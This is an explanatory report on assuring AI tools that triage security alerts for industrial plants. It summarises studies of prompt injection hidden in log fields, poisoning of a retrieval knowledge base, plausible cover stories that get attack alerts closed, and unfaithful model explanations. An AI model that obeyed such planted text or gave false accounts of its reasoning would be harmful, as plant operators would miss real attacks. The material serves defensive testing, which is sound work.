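*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly an AI model can be misled when it chooses its own log searches. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from an office-type network under attack and gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 1,247 alerts to investigate one at a time by searching the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

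Empty searches partly explain why the model dismissed attack alerts. When it worked step by step, using each result to guide the next search, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% if at least one returned a record. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the search covered the wrong hour or used the wrong name for a pump. Any statement that something did not happen should therefore link to the searches behind it and show the devices and time range they covered and the number of records found.

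Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but introduced 79 errors, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132. Tsegai and colleagues had more success with a system that divides the work among three agents. One proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The system also requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five simpler approaches.

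That is a large improvement, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, which may have inflated the result. The test also covered a narrow range of attacks, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. Newer models may need less help. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at telling true alerts from false ones, and weaker results for less capable models. That test used 135 alerts from non-industrial traffic, and one of its two datasets contained only five real attacks.

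There is little evidence about fabrication by language models in industrial monitoring. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that calls a language model only when simple rules find something suspicious, restricts its answer to a fixed format and removes reports that contradict the physics of the process. The tool raised no alarms outside the four attack periods in its test, whereas a conventional detector flagged 273 normal windows. The researchers saw no invented attack tactics, but they examined the output after filtering, so the result supports using such filters but does not show how often the model fabricates without them.

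### Hostile text in the logs

Many log fields contain text that an outsider chose. On ordinary networks, these include the address requested from a web server and the user name in a failed login. In a plant, such text includes device names, comments in controller programs and notes on work orders. The usual advice is to treat all of it as untrusted by marking the fields, filtering suspicious phrases, or limiting what the model may write.

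In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested these defences with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, on synthetic logs of attacks on ordinary IT systems. They added hostile text to 120 malicious log entries for each combination of attack, defence and task. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. False claims of authority and text that imitated the tool's formatting succeeded much more often. The table gives the share of entries for which these two attacks succeeded, with no defence and with the strictest one, which marked the fields as untrusted and restricted the answer to fixed choices.

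| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, strictest defence | Imitated formatting, no defence | Imitated formatting, strictest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise it | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable, probably because a summary can go wrong in more ways than a label. Most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out, softened it or concluded that no action was needed, without ever calling it benign. Software that looks for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them. Adding defences did not always help. Marking the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false authority in classification from 68% to 15%, but restricting the answer as well raised it to 33%.

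Filtering can also remove evidence of an attack, such as a suspicious string in a log. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested four models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on simulated office-network cases. In 19% to 25% of all cases, depending on the model, the model judged the severity correctly from clean evidence but wrongly once the alerts, logs, tickets or stored notes contained hostile text. Removing suspicious text increased this share for every model, to between 28% and 34%. When the task was to list indicators of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, the models found only 51% to 75% of them after a broad filter was applied.

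A fixed rule on the result helped most. For example, if the evidence showed abuse of a privileged account, the severity was critical whatever the model had written. Together with some filtering, such rules cut the damage to between 2% and 6%. A plant could similarly rate any change to a controller's program as at least high severity. The rule should only set a minimum, since one rule in the study could also lower a critical rating to high. Such rules cover only events that somebody listed in advance, and those in the study closely matched its test scenarios, so the gains would probably be smaller elsewhere.

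None of these defences deals well with a plausible lie. In Canale's simulation, fixed phrases that told the model how to classify an alert almost never worked. In a second experiment, an attacker could write a cover story into fields such as a program's file path or the justification for a request, see the verdict and try again. After the first attempt, the smaller Gemini model closed 22% of the cases it would otherwise have kept open, and within eight attempts it had closed 56%. Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first attempt and no more after that. These percentages are based on only about 25 cases for each model. A real attacker would seldom see the verdict, but the first attempt doesn't require any feedback.

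The stories that worked were false statements of the kind that analysts use every day, such as an authorisation for urgent repair work, and contained no instructions. A plant equivalent would be a work order for a valve test that nobody scheduled. Telling the model to treat the work order as data does not help, because the model already does. The remedy is to check the claim against a source that the attacker cannot write to, such as the maintenance planner's own calendar.

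All three injection studies were laboratory experiments on office-type or cloud systems. They show what can happen once hostile text reaches a model, but not how often attackers attempt this kind of attack or how an AI assistant in a plant would respond.

### Retrieving past cases

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means that software looks up relevant documents and adds them to a language model's input before the model writes. It lets an assistant use past incidents without retraining, and the retrieved cases give an analyst something to check. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, built a tool of this kind, RAG-IDS, and attacked it. The tool classifies network flows, each a record of one exchange between two machines, in four steps:

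1. Software reduces the flow to 77 statistics, leaving out addresses and time stamps.
2. A template turns the statistics into a description in words.
3. An embedding model converts the description into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar descriptions lie close together. A search that combines this closeness with keyword matching fetches the five most similar cases from a knowledge base of 2,000 past flows, each with a label such as "benign" or "worm".
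4. A language model, Mistral-7B, reads the new flow and the five cases, chooses a class and explains its choice.

The poisoning attack adds descriptions of real attacks, labelled "benign", to the knowledge base. The false label does not change their embeddings, so when a similar attack occurs, the tool retrieves these descriptions ahead of other cases, along with the wrong label.

Against this, Apurba and colleagues gave each retrieved case a suspicion score with three parts. The trust score penalises a case whose similarity to the new flow is below 0.40. The prompt sanitiser looks for known injection phrases and for text that resembles examples of injection. Despite its name, it does not edit anything. The label-consistency check compares a case's label with its description. It uses the average embedding of each class, and if the case lies closest to a class other than its own, the penalty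 is

penalty = (distance to own class − distance to nearest class) / distance to own class

A case labelled "benign" that lies 0.8 from the benign average and 0.2 from the worm average has a penalty of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The tool adds up the three parts, multiplies the sum by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the case's retrieval score. Suspicious cases move down the ranking but stay in the knowledge base.

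The main test used 499 flows, about 50 from each of ten classes, and three random seeds. It measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten classes, which gives a rare class such as worms as much weight as harmless traffic. The study defines recovery as the defended tool's score divided by the score of the clean, undefended tool. The last column below divides the undefended tool's score by that same clean score.

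| Added poison, relative to the knowledge base | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, defended | Recovery | Same ratio, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 | – | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Recovery fell from 1.0 at 1% poisoning to 0.57 at 30%. The undefended tool kept 62% of its performance at 30% poisoning, so the 0.57 does not show that the defence saved more than half of the tool's performance. At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the defence made no difference or did slight harm. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the reordering pushes useful clean cases down the list.

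They also switched the parts of the defence on and off. The label-consistency check alone gave almost the same scores as all three parts together, and without it the scores barely differed from those of the undefended tool. The researchers take this as evidence that the check is the main source of robustness. It did have the main effect, but at 30% poisoning it lowered the score only from 0.170 to 0.153. The researchers also calculated the check's class averages before any poisoning, which a plant may not be able to do. An attacker might get past the check by writing descriptions that resemble benign traffic, but the researchers did not test this.

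The injection results are more encouraging, although the defence contributed little to them. The researchers added one of five hostile messages to a retrieved case. The message flipped the model's answer in 0.6% to 2.4% of trials when the model also saw four clean cases, and in 35% to 55% when the altered case was the only one. The clean cases evidently diluted the message. The defence works by reordering cases, so it had no effect when there was only one. With five cases, it lowered macro-F1 for three of the five messages, including a drop from 0.240 to 0.161 for the message that claimed an administrator's authority. The practical lesson for owners is to retrieve several cases from sources that one person cannot alter together.

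RAG-IDS was also a poor detector on clean data. It scored 0.270, while XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same test set. Random guessing would score about 0.10. The search step seems to cause much of the problem. In a separate test on 200 flows, the five retrieved cases included at least one of the right class only 19% of the time. Five cases picked at random would do so about 41% of the time, because the knowledge base holds equal numbers of cases from ten classes. The search apparently tended to return five cases of the same wrong class, so explanations that cite them refer to real but irrelevant cases.

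The flows came from an ordinary network dataset, CIC-UNSW-NB15, with no industrial traffic. Apurba and colleagues describe further stages that write an incident report and choose a response, but they did not evaluate them. They evaluated only the class the tool chose and did not measure whether its explanations were true or useful to an analyst.

An owner who wants a knowledge base of plant incidents can keep the same approval and provenance records for it as for training data. Once someone finds a mislabelled case, an engineer can correct or delete it in a minute, and the next answer will no longer use the mislabelled version. A trained model would need retraining to fix the same error.

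### Checking an explanation by changing the input

An analyst cannot tell from an explanation whether it reflects the model's decision. A tester can check by changing the evidence the explanation cites and rerunning the tool. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, using two public datasets of recorded traffic from Modbus, a common protocol for communicating with industrial controllers.

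In one study, researchers used software to reduce each message to six short codes for features such as its direction, the type of command and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o labelled the message normal or critical, and the researchers then asked it, in a second request, to justify the label by quoting some of the codes. On one dataset, GPT-4o found 96% of critical messages, compared with 88% for LightGBM, the best conventional classifier. On the other dataset, GPT-4o and LightGBM both found every critical message, but the conventional classifiers were more accurate overall.

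| Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the quoted codes | Same label, with no loss of stated confidence, in 95.6% of cases |
| Remove the quoted codes | Label changed in 73.2% of cases (95.3% of critical and 44.2% of normal messages) |
| Make the one edit that the model said would reverse the label | Label changed in 23.4% of cases |

Every quotation exactly matched the message, so the explanations would have received a perfect score if only their source links had been checked. Tests that changed the input showed that the quoted codes nearly always affected the decision for critical messages, but that the model usually gave normal messages the same label without them. This weakness matters because analysts rely on the explanations for normal messages when they leave an event alone. The model's claims about what would have changed its decision were wrong more than three-quarters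 of the time.

These tests show whether the quoted evidence affects the model's label, but they don't show whether it is good evidence of an attack. A model that always treated rare commands as critical would pass and still be wrong whenever an engineer used one legitimately. Removing a code also produces an incomplete message unlike anything in normal traffic, so some labels may have changed because of the gap. The study did not involve operators or test injection, though its input format might resist injection fairly well because an intruder cannot write a sentence in six fixed codes.

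Another approach leaves most of the decision to a statistical detector instead of the language model. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses SWaT, the small water treatment plant, as its main example. The detector learns how each sensor behaves for each combination of pump and valve states. When a reading departs from that pattern, the language model receives the detector's findings instead of the raw numbers and writes a diagnosis with steps for the operator to check. The reasons for a clear alert come from the detector, so a tester can compare the language model's text with those reasons line by line. In ambiguous cases, the language model helps to decide, so those cases need the same tests as any other model decision.

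### Replay, abstention and limited access

Replaying known incidents tests the whole chain from alert to text. The owner feeds recorded attacks, equipment faults and quiet days through the assistant and compares its summaries with what investigators later established. Running each incident twice, once as recorded and once with hostile text added, as Dai and Guerra-Manzanares did, helps show how much damage the hostile text causes. Repeating the runs also helps, since Canale found that Gemini 4 could give different answers to the same input even at its most predictable setting.

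A replay gives little evidence of how a tool will handle attacks that are not in the collection. When Canale trained a small model to sort alerts and left ten types of attack out of the training data, the model wrongly closed 11% of alerts on attacks of familiar types and 36% of those on the missing types. A commercial model may also have been trained on public reports about a famous incident or the SWaT attacks. If the owner's plant has had unpublished incidents, they make a fairer test.

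If an assistant is allowed to answer "unknown", it can leave uncertain cases to a person. RAG-IDS answered "unknown" for 14% of flows. The option helps only if the model tends to use it in cases it would otherwise get wrong, and it cannot catch wrong answers given with high confidence. The small models that Canale trained reported a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so a rule that sent lower-confidence answers to analysts never applied.

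A rule based on the evidence may be safer than one based on stated confidence. One such rule would bar an assistant from closing an alert if its searches found nothing. In the experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, this rule would have caught 211 of the 602 attack alerts missed across the five approaches. It would also have sent analysts another 937 harmless alerts, or between four and five for each attack alert caught. At least 18% of the alerts in that test came from attacks, and this ratio would be far higher in a plant where attacks are much rarer.

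With read-only access, the assistant works on copies of plant data and cannot send commands or change settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise pushing data out of the OT network, which fits this arrangement well. Read-only access prevents an injected instruction from opening a valve, but it does not stop one from corrupting a summary. The model that Pandey and Bhujang tested could only produce text, and false claims of authority still misled it.

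An assistant's permission to close alerts needs its own limit, because a closed alert leaves the analyst's queue even if the assistant takes no action on the plant. Canale's final design sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when its stated confidence is high. Better detection earlier in the chain also gave the model cleaner alerts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 left at least one alert open for each of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, it left four attacks without an alert. The limit reduces reliance on the model, but the model can still close the alerts for an attack that earlier software scores as low risk.

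### A faithful summary of false data

All the methods above compare the assistant's text with records, so they can miss errors in the records themselves. Suppose a tank's level sensor sticks at 60% while the tank fills. The assistant writes that the level has been steady at 60% for an hour and cites 60 rows in the historian. The rows exist and support the statement, and if a tester changes them, the summary changes too. Nobody has injected anything, and the knowledge base is sound. An assistant with read-only access and permission to abstain would have no reason to abstain.

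The assistant can at least limit its claims to the data it has. In this case, it can write "the historian shows 60%" instead of "the tank is at 60%", which is false. An owner can require this wording for every measurement, along with the result of any independent check. If the flow meters imply that the level should have risen by half a metre, the summary should give that figure next to the sensor's reading and not call the tank steady until someone has measured the level.

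## How wrong outputs mislead analysts

A summary that repeats a stuck sensor's 60% reading causes harm only when somebody acts on it. That action depends on the analyst's situational awareness (their picture of the plant). This picture can be wrong in four ways, and each tends to lead to a different mistake.

| Error | Example at the waterworks | Likely wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| An event missed | Someone forges the tank level and no alert appears | Nobody acts, and the tank overflows |
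| An event invented | The detector flags normal pumping as an attack | The operator shuts down a healthy process |
| An event placed on the wrong equipment | The asset inventory lists pump 2's address under pump 1 | The operator isolates pump 1 and leaves the attacker in control of pump 2 |
| A real event wrongly explained or ranked | The assistant calls the forged level a faulty sensor, low priority | A technician gets a work order for next week, and the attack continues |

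An unnecessary shutdown can cause harm even when it seems cautious, because stopping pumps may lower the pressure in water mains and restarting a process has its own hazards. CISA and ASD's ACSC list downtime and safety incidents among the possible effects of false alarms from AI, and warn that these alarms can distract operators and lead them to make further errors.

Placing an event on the wrong equipment causes two errors, because the analyst believes that a healthy pump is compromised and that a compromised pump is healthy. A wrong explanation may be the hardest error to notice because much of the output is right. For example, a real alert may include the correct time and tank but wrongly list a faulty sensor as the cause, which gives the technician a plausible repair to make.

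### Manipulation of view and loss of view

MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking industrial control systems, separates false information from missing information. *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers attacks that change the information reported to operators or controllers, so the process may be in a very different state from the one on the screen. Operators may then cause the damage through their own commands. In *Loss of View* (2020), the information stops arriving, and someone has to go to the equipment to restart it or run it by hand. *Denial of View* covers interruptions that end when the interference stops.

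In 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-accessible controllers at American water utilities, which could then no longer monitor equipment such as water towers. MITRE classes this as loss of view. It is disruptive, but staff know they cannot see the tower and can send someone to look. If attackers instead falsify the readings, which MITRE calls manipulation of view, staff have no reason to send anyone.

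These terms describe what an attacker does, so they don't cover an assistant that fabricates a maintenance visit unprompted. The distinction still helps an owner decide how a tool should fail. If a detector stops receiving data, its display should go blank or show an error, because continuing to show the last normal score turns a loss of view into something much closer to a manipulated view.

### Stuxnet

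Stuxnet, which did not involve an AI tool, is the best-documented case of false readings reaching operators. The malware attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became publicly known in 2010.

Many accounts mix up Stuxnet's two attacks. The earlier one was meant to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues), an analysis by the security company Symantec, describes code that waited for the plant to run steadily, stored 21 snapshots of its readings one second apart, and replayed them while it closed valves. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the 21 seconds ran in a constant loop. The control-room screens would have shown normal operation, and alarm software would have had nothing to react to. The plant's own control program kept running, but it also received the false values, and its commands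 no longer had any effect.

The later attack changed the speed of the rotors without replaying any data. It suspended the control program for up to an hour, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speed. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen value would look right on any screen. Meanwhile the rotors sped up from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600. In a different run about a month later, they slowed to 120 and then sped back up. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard these changes if they had taken off their ear protection.

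The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. McDonald and colleagues call the success of the earlier version unclear, and Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers it infected. Staff at Natanz also had reason to expect some centrifuges to break. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, and Langner points out that isolated centrifuges routinely appeared on the plant's screens. The operators could therefore have made two of the four errors together, missing the attack on their displays and then blaming its effects on ordinary wear.

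A process-measurement detector that took its data from the same controllers would have received the same replayed data. Software could have spotted the loop only if someone had thought to look for exact repeats. The sound of the rotors was better evidence because it didn't pass through the controllers.

### Too many alerts to read

An attacker has less need to hide if false alarms keep analysts too busy to investigate. Suppose a network detector divides each day's traffic into 10,000 time windows, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 90% of the malicious windows and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. The attacker then alters the inputs so that the false-alarm rate rises to 3%.

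| | Before | After inputs are altered |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms, from 9,990 harmless windows | about 100 | about 300 |
| Total alerts | about 109 | about 309 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 3% |
| Work at five minutes an alert | 9 hours | 26 hours |

The detector still finds 9 of the 10 malicious windows, so a test of its detection rate would show no change. But if the plant's analysts can review only 109 alerts a day and take them in no particular order, they will now reach only about three of the nine real ones, which lowers the detection rate in practice from 90% to roughly 32%.

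If a year had only ten malicious windows, about one alert in 4,000 would be real at the original 1% false-alarm rate. Office networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts there handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

More staff would solve only part of this. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent. It adds that false alarms often make up more than 95% of an intrusion detector's output. In the right-hand column above, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 97% of the time. Analysts therefore learn to close alerts quickly, and an attacker who can produce harmless-looking false alarms can reinforce the habit for weeks before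 doing anything else.

### Automation bias

Alert fatigue leads people to dismiss a tool's output, whereas automation bias leads them to accept it over other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes an older definition that divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. Omission errors produce the missed events in the first table, and commission errors can produce the other three kinds. An analyst can easily be affected by both fatigue and automation bias, ignoring the detector's many alerts and then trusting the assistant that sorts them.

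The closest recent experiment concerns drones. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning, rather than working analysts, and divided them into three groups of 19. Each person checked the same 20 verdicts from an intrusion detector, 14 right and six wrong. One group saw only the verdict, another had a dashboard of charts explaining it, and the third could question a language model about the same explanations. Participants recorded a decision before and after using the interface.

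| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the detector's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first decision when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised overall accuracy. But accepting all 20 of the detector's verdicts would have scored 70%, so people using the detector did hardly better than the detector alone. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by leading people to agree with a detector that was usually right. When the detector was wrong, people who had started with the correct answer mostly gave it up.

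*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists several tests for excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy. By that test, all three groups relied too much on the detector, though the verdict-only group did so only slightly. The gap between 29% and 11% is less certain, because each group had only 19 people and the published significance tests compare all three groups together.

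Studies of other professions suggest that wrong outputs mislead experts too, though less than novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops include both the loss of useful help and the harm from bad advice.

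Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical experts judging tissue samples, wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That rate understates the danger of any single piece of wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Correct advice reversed a wrong first judgement in only 29 assessments, so the changes of mind did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

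Pilots may be a better comparison for control-room operators than doctors are, since they also monitor automated equipment and have to act quickly. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. The AI recommended one that was a poor choice because of the traffic there. Six of eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose that airport without considering traffic, compared with one of eight who had no AI support. With groups that small, the true difference could be anything from almost none to very large.

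*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the clearest findings of bias came from paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while experts doing something close to their own job showed much weaker effects or none. This is some reason to expect a plant's analysts to resist wrong advice, but radiologists were an exception, so professional experience alone is not enough to assume it.

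### Explanations and confidence scores

In the drone experiment, explanations improved decisions on average but made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict. An owner who measured only average accuracy would have missed the second effect. The style of explanation may also matter. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated office-type alerts using each of four explanation styles in turn.

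| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The written reason was the fastest to use, and it was the novices who tended to accept it uncritically. Showing people what would have changed the recommendation made them inspect the alert for longer, and they made better decisions. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

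Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the results preliminary. The main limitation is that every participant always had some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show that any of the four kinds is better than none. It also gives no separate result for wrong recommendations, which an owner worried about misplaced trust would need. A statement about what would have changed the output can help only if it is true, and GPT-4o's statements of this kind about Modbus traffic usually were not.

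Neither experiment settles whether confidence scores help. Nguyen and colleagues made the detector's confidence unreliable so that participants could not use it as a shortcut. A score that tracks accuracy might well do better. Before displaying a score, an owner can check it against past results. About nine in ten of the outputs given 90% confidence should have been right. If the score fails that check, analysts are probably better off without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC treat it as an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for OT.

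### Students, office analysts and plant staff

No published experiment appears to have given plant operators or OT analysts wrong advice from an AI security tool and measured how many followed it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) uses a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant to compare a group that has an AI suggestion box with one that does not. A similar simulator with some deliberately wrong suggestions would supply much of the missing evidence.

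Until then, the existing results transfer better to some staff than to others. People trained in IT security who have just started monitoring a plant have a lot in common with Rajhans's students. An operator with 20 years at the same waterworks, by contrast, knows how fast the tank fills and who was on site that morning, and may have to answer for an overflow.

Other kinds of training can matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong on easy items, the academy group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds.

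The experiments also differ from plant conditions in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants with nothing at stake may check less carefully than an operator would. But in the drone study the detector was wrong in six of 20 cases, which is often enough to keep people suspicious. A tool in a plant might go months without an obvious mistake, so an analyst who then receives a false summary has had a long time to learn to trust it. The published percentages therefore give a plant reason to measure its own staff, but they are a poor substitute for those measurements.

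### Exercises with planted errors

Human review is a common safeguard against errors by AI tools, and an owner can test it much like any other. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for security operations centres that plants synthetic attacks among ordinary alerts and scores how accurately analysts identify and investigate them. To test review of an AI tool, testers would also plant wrong outputs: a false all-clear, an invented attack, an alert on the wrong pump, and a real attack explained as a sensor fault.

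Scoring how well an analyst catches false outputs requires two figures, the override rate when the tool is wrong and the override rate when it is right, because an analyst who rejects everything will catch every false output. In an invented example, an analyst rejects 12 of 20 false outputs and three of 20 true ones, giving override rates of 60% and 15%. With only 20 false outputs, the true rate behind the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Pooling results from several analysts narrows the range but can hide one shift that accepts everything.

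Override rates from everyday work are much harder to interpret. If analysts reject 1% of a tool's outputs, the tool may be very good or the analysts may have stopped reading, and the log looks the same either way. The planted outputs distinguish these cases because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

An exercise in which half the outputs are false will make people unusually careful. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions to build trust, which is easy to copy. Planting one false output a month in normal work is more realistic still, but collecting 20 results would take 20 months. An analyst who believes a planted alert may also ask the control room to stop a pump, a risk that office networks mostly lack. Someone who knows about the exercise must be able to intercept that request, or the exercise should run on a copy of the system.

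*The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes an untested exercise that begins with a compromised operator display and unreliable production records. Participants would have to contain the problem safely and establish what the plant had been doing, and would get no credit for restarting the line alone.

Results like these can guide changes to how people work. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, summarises flight-simulator experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy. Participants also performed better when instructors had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when correcting it took extra work. If closing an alert takes one click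 but disputing the assistant's explanation takes an eight-field form, the owner should expect few disputes.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest building in steps that make people pause and check before they decide. For example, an analyst could record a first judgement before seeing the assistant's. This is evidently not enough on its own, since participants in the drone study recorded a first judgement and many then abandoned it. A supervisor could at least use the record to see how often analysts change their judgement.

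### A necessary check and a weak one

One argument for human review is that people have information the tool lacks. An operator may smell chlorine or hear a pump labouring. People can also notice a kind of error that no tester thought to include in the tests. CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety and want a person involved in critical decisions about the plant. Even imperfect review has value. The very experienced radiologists were right in nearly half the cases where the suggestion was wrong, while a plant without a reviewer would act on every false output.

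This argument holds only if the reviewer has the skills and information to disagree. The agencies warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills, and they recommend training staff to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. An owner can test these skills by switching the tool off for a shift in a simulator and timing how long the team takes to find a fault. More often, reviewers lack the information. An analyst who checks the summary of the stuck level sensor against the historian will find the same 60% reading there, and will approve a false statement despite following the procedure. To catch the error, the analyst needs an independent source, such as a separate flow meter or a colleague at the tank.

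A second reviewer is likely to be wrong about the same cases as the first if both read the same screen and the same fluent summary. If each missed half of all false outputs independently, together they would miss only a quarter, but shared mistakes would make that proportion higher. *Check the box!* describes another flight-simulator experiment, in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

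Review is least reliable for missed events, because analysts normally review what a tool shows them. In the base-rate example, the detector misses one malicious window a day and leaves it among roughly 9,900 quiet ones. An analyst who inspected 100 of these at random each day would have about a 1% chance of opening the malicious one, and might still not recognise it. Planting test attacks in the detector's inputs is a far better use of that time.

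For the other three errors, review seems worthwhile where the analyst can consult a source the tool did not write. How much weight review deserves then depends on what the exercises find. A result such as "analysts on the night shift rejected 12 of 20 planted false explanations" shows how well review works, which a rule that an analyst checks every alert does not. That particular result would not be very reassuring, because the analysts failed to reject the other eight.

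## Matching assurance methods to risks in one assurance case

Exercises with planted errors test one part of the path from the tank to the analyst's decision. Tests of the archive, the detector and the assistant each cover another part, and an assurance case has to combine their results. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute and when it stops being valid.

| Risk area | What can go wrong | Evidence | What the evidence cannot show | Who can produce it | What makes it out of date |
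|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned, contaminated, mislabelled or missing records | Provenance records, signatures, contamination tests, a protected reference set | That every stored reading matched the real process | Owner's engineers, or the supplier of a pre-trained model | New equipment, retraining, a calibration or clock error that someone finds later |
| Model behaviour | Evasion, replay, drift, altered model or settings | Adaptive attack tests, physical checks, hardware-in-the-loop trials, a daily test on fixed readings | That an attacker with more access or a new method would fail | Independent testers, with the supplier's help | New pump, sensor, setpoint or controller program, any detector update |
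| Generated outputs | Fabrication, prompt injection, poisoned knowledge base, misleading explanation | Replayed incidents with and without hostile text, source links, tests that change the input | That the records behind the text are true | Owner and supplier, using incidents with known causes | New language model, instructions, knowledge base or log format |
| Human use | Missed events, alert fatigue, automation bias | Exercises with planted errors, override rates | How staff will behave after a year without a visible mistake | Owner | Staff turnover, a new screen layout, a change in the false-alarm rate |

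Evidence from one row can fill some of the gaps in another. For example, a manual measurement from the same day can show that the historian held the true level, which replayed incidents can't show. The owner should record any remaining gaps as doubts.

### A case for an invented waterworks

Suppose a waterworks has a raw-water tank with two outlet pumps. An anomaly detector reads levels and flows from the historian, and a language-model assistant summarises each alert. The assistant has read-only access and cannot close alerts. The owner's top claim is that, from April to September, with both outlet pumps in service:

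- if someone falsifies the tank's level by at least ten percentage points, an analyst requests a manual measurement within 30 minutes in at least 70% of cases
- the tools cause an average of no more than two unnecessary measurements a week.

The second limit is there because a detector could easily meet the first by raising an alert every few minutes. Each risk area then needs its own claim.

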